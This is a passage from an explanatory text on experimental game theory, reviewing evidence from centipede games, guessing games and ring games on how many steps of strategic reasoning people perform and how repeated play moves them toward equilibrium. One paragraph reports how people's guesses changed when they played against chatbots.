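When Bob knew the state, everyone made the right choice. In the three uncertain cases, between 53% and 83% of people bet, although deletion implies that they should all refuse. The model predicts widespread betting, which Nash equilibrium does not, but it wrongly predicts the most betting in Ann's second case, where people bet least often of the three.

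#### Centipede games and mechanisms

Centipede experiments produce even fewer equilibrium outcomes. Lin and Palfrey describe a 12-stage experiment by Rosemarie Nagel and Fang Fang Tang (1998). Each player chose in advance when to take, if at all, without seeing the other's choice, and so had seven strategies. Over many repetitions, only 0.5% of outcomes matched the equilibrium, in which the first player takes at once.

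This rate is below the cognitive-hierarchy model's prediction for τ = 1.5. In that model, level-0 players make up 22% of the population and choose to take at the first stage one time in seven, so they alone would produce that choice about 3% of the time. People committed to a plan before the game began, so mistakes in reacting to earlier moves cannot explain the result.

Planners who want to use deletion face the same difficulty. Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavaş (1996) tested mechanisms like those Abreu and Matsushima designed, using two simple coordination games. Each game had one obvious equilibrium, and the mechanism was supposed to lead players to a different one. Some players chose as intended, but more stayed with the obvious equilibrium. In one game, a version of the mechanism that should have worked better in theory did worse.

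### Why people stop

Someone who names 22 in a large guessing game might be unable to think any further, or might have worked out that the equilibrium is 0 but expect everyone else to name about 33. Researchers need evidence beyond the choice itself to tell which explanation is right.

#### Evidence that beliefs matter

People's explanations suggest that some deliberately stop short of the equilibrium. Grosskopf and Nagel describe a study by Antoni Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (2002) of guessing games in newspapers. Almost half of the readers who sent comments argued that 0 was the equilibrium. Of these, 80% chose a higher number because they expected others not to choose 0, though most stayed below 10. However, readers who enter such a contest and send comments are unlikely to be typical.

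Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) studied how people play such games in a laboratory experiment with 16 two-person guessing games. Players had different limits and multipliers, so the games needed between 3 and 52 rounds of deletion. They recorded the numbers people chose and which payoff information they looked up. According to Rydval and colleagues, Costa-Gomes and Crawford concluded that many deviations from equilibrium came from players' beliefs about others, not from irrationality or confusion.

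Another test is to give the same players different opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had people play a three-person guessing game with a multiplier of two-thirds, first against other students and later against the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. By their count, deletion takes 11 rounds when guesses are whole numbers. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against chatbots, and the share who guessed 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 people who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six said that chatbots could reason their way to it, and four expected them to cooperate.

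Some of the change may come from practice, because everyone played against people first. The fall in the average is no longer statistically significant if the session that began with the game against people is excluded. The beliefs were also mistaken. The 2023 versions of both chatbots chose 50, so any number below 50 would have won.

#### Evidence that people reach their own limits

The two-person game gives the strongest evidence that people guess positive numbers because of limits in their own reasoning, rather than their beliefs about others. No belief about the opponent can make a positive number better than 0, so people who choose one have not found the dominant strategy. Grosskopf and Nagel infer that the same limits explain most positive guesses in larger groups. That inference goes too far if many participants misread the two-person game, as Chou and colleagues found.

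Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) measured how many steps of deletion people complete by using ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's. In Kneeland's version, the fourth player has a dominant strategy, and each of the other three should choose the best reply to the next player's strategy. *Revealed Information* (2024) describes how researchers use ring games to study beliefs about other people's beliefs.

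People played every position in two games that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs. The change switched which of that player's strategies was dominant, so someone in an earlier position had a reason to respond only if they reasoned all the way to the fourth player. Kneeland found that:

- **One step or more:** 93% of people were rational.
- **Two steps or more:** 71% also believed that others were rational.
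- **Three steps or more:** 44% also believed that others believed this.
- **Four steps or more:** 22% went at least one step further.

These shares imply an average of at least 2.3 steps, which is above most estimates of τ. Ring games may make each step easier to see than guessing games do. But ring games do not show why people stop, since someone who completes two steps may be unable to do a third or may doubt that the other players have completed two.

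Not every experiment shows such a gradual decline. *Are You More Strategic than a Fifth Grader?* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a game played by a chain of three players. Children and adults tended to solve either all three positions or only the one with an obvious answer. Almost everyone who could reason one step about others could also reason two. Ability rose sharply between the ages of 8 and 12 and changed little afterwards. If reasoning works like this, people who understand the method but stop early probably do so because of what they expect from others.

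#### Combining the two explanations

In Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's (2016) model, which Lin and Palfrey summarise, players weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. Their ability and the stakes affect how far they reason, and their beliefs about the opponent affect how much of that reasoning they use. A player who can think five steps ahead may choose like a level-2 player against someone who seems naive. Higher stakes should lead people to think further, and a different opponent can change their choice even if their own understanding stays the same.

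Some of Camerer and colleagues' data fit this account. In a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, the estimated τ was 4.9 for people playing for $4 a round and 2.0 for those playing for $1. But the high-stakes group had only 14 people, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The gains from thinking further are often small. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much more people would have earned if they had used the model to predict others' choices and then chosen the best reply. The increase was 7% to 9% of actual earnings in four of the five data sets, and 40% in the games with mixed equilibria. Stopping after one or two steps may therefore be sensible when another step takes effort.

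Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, asked people for their complete strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, and for their beliefs about others' strategies. They classified a substantial share of people as level 1 or level 2, and people with higher cognitive ability or more experience tended to reason at higher levels. The result supports the view that people's levels depend partly on skill, although deletion does not solve this game.

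### What repetition changes

Crawford and colleagues conclude that people with enough experience of similar games tend to move towards equilibrium. They may get there without understanding why. Grosskopf and Nagel had fixed pairs play the two-person guessing game ten times and varied what they learned after each round:

| Feedback after each round | People | Share who named 0 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
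| **Partner's number and own payoff** | 34 | 73.5% |
| **Own payoff only** | 46 | 26.1% |
| **None** | 52 | 25.0% |

People who learned only whether they had won did no better than those who learned nothing. Seeing the partner's number helped because players could copy or undercut a winning choice. One player wrote in round 10 that 0 was worth trying because the partner kept winning with it. Even with this information, more than a third of losers lowered their number but stayed above the one that had just beaten them.

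Grosskopf and Nagel then looked for signs of understanding by switching people between games. People raised their numbers both when they moved from the two-person game to a large group and when they moved in the opposite direction. The first increase could be a sensible response, because 0 is no longer dominant in a large group and other people may guess high. The second occurred even though 0 had just become the dominant choice. The researchers therefore attribute both increases to starting a new game.

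Repeated play also moves larger groups toward equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues report that average guesses move close to 0 when the same group plays several times, and that people quickly learn to name high numbers when the multiplier is above 1. In these games, a group can reach an equilibrium after several rounds even if no member could have carried out the deletion at the start.

Repetition does not have the same effect in the centipede game, where Nagel and Tang's figure of 0.5% already includes many repetitions. In a guessing game with a multiplier below 1, the winning number is usually below the average, so each result gives people a reason to guess lower next time. In a centipede game, a player can earn much more by waiting than by taking at once if the other player also waits. People whose partners wait have no reason to start taking at the first stage, however often they play.
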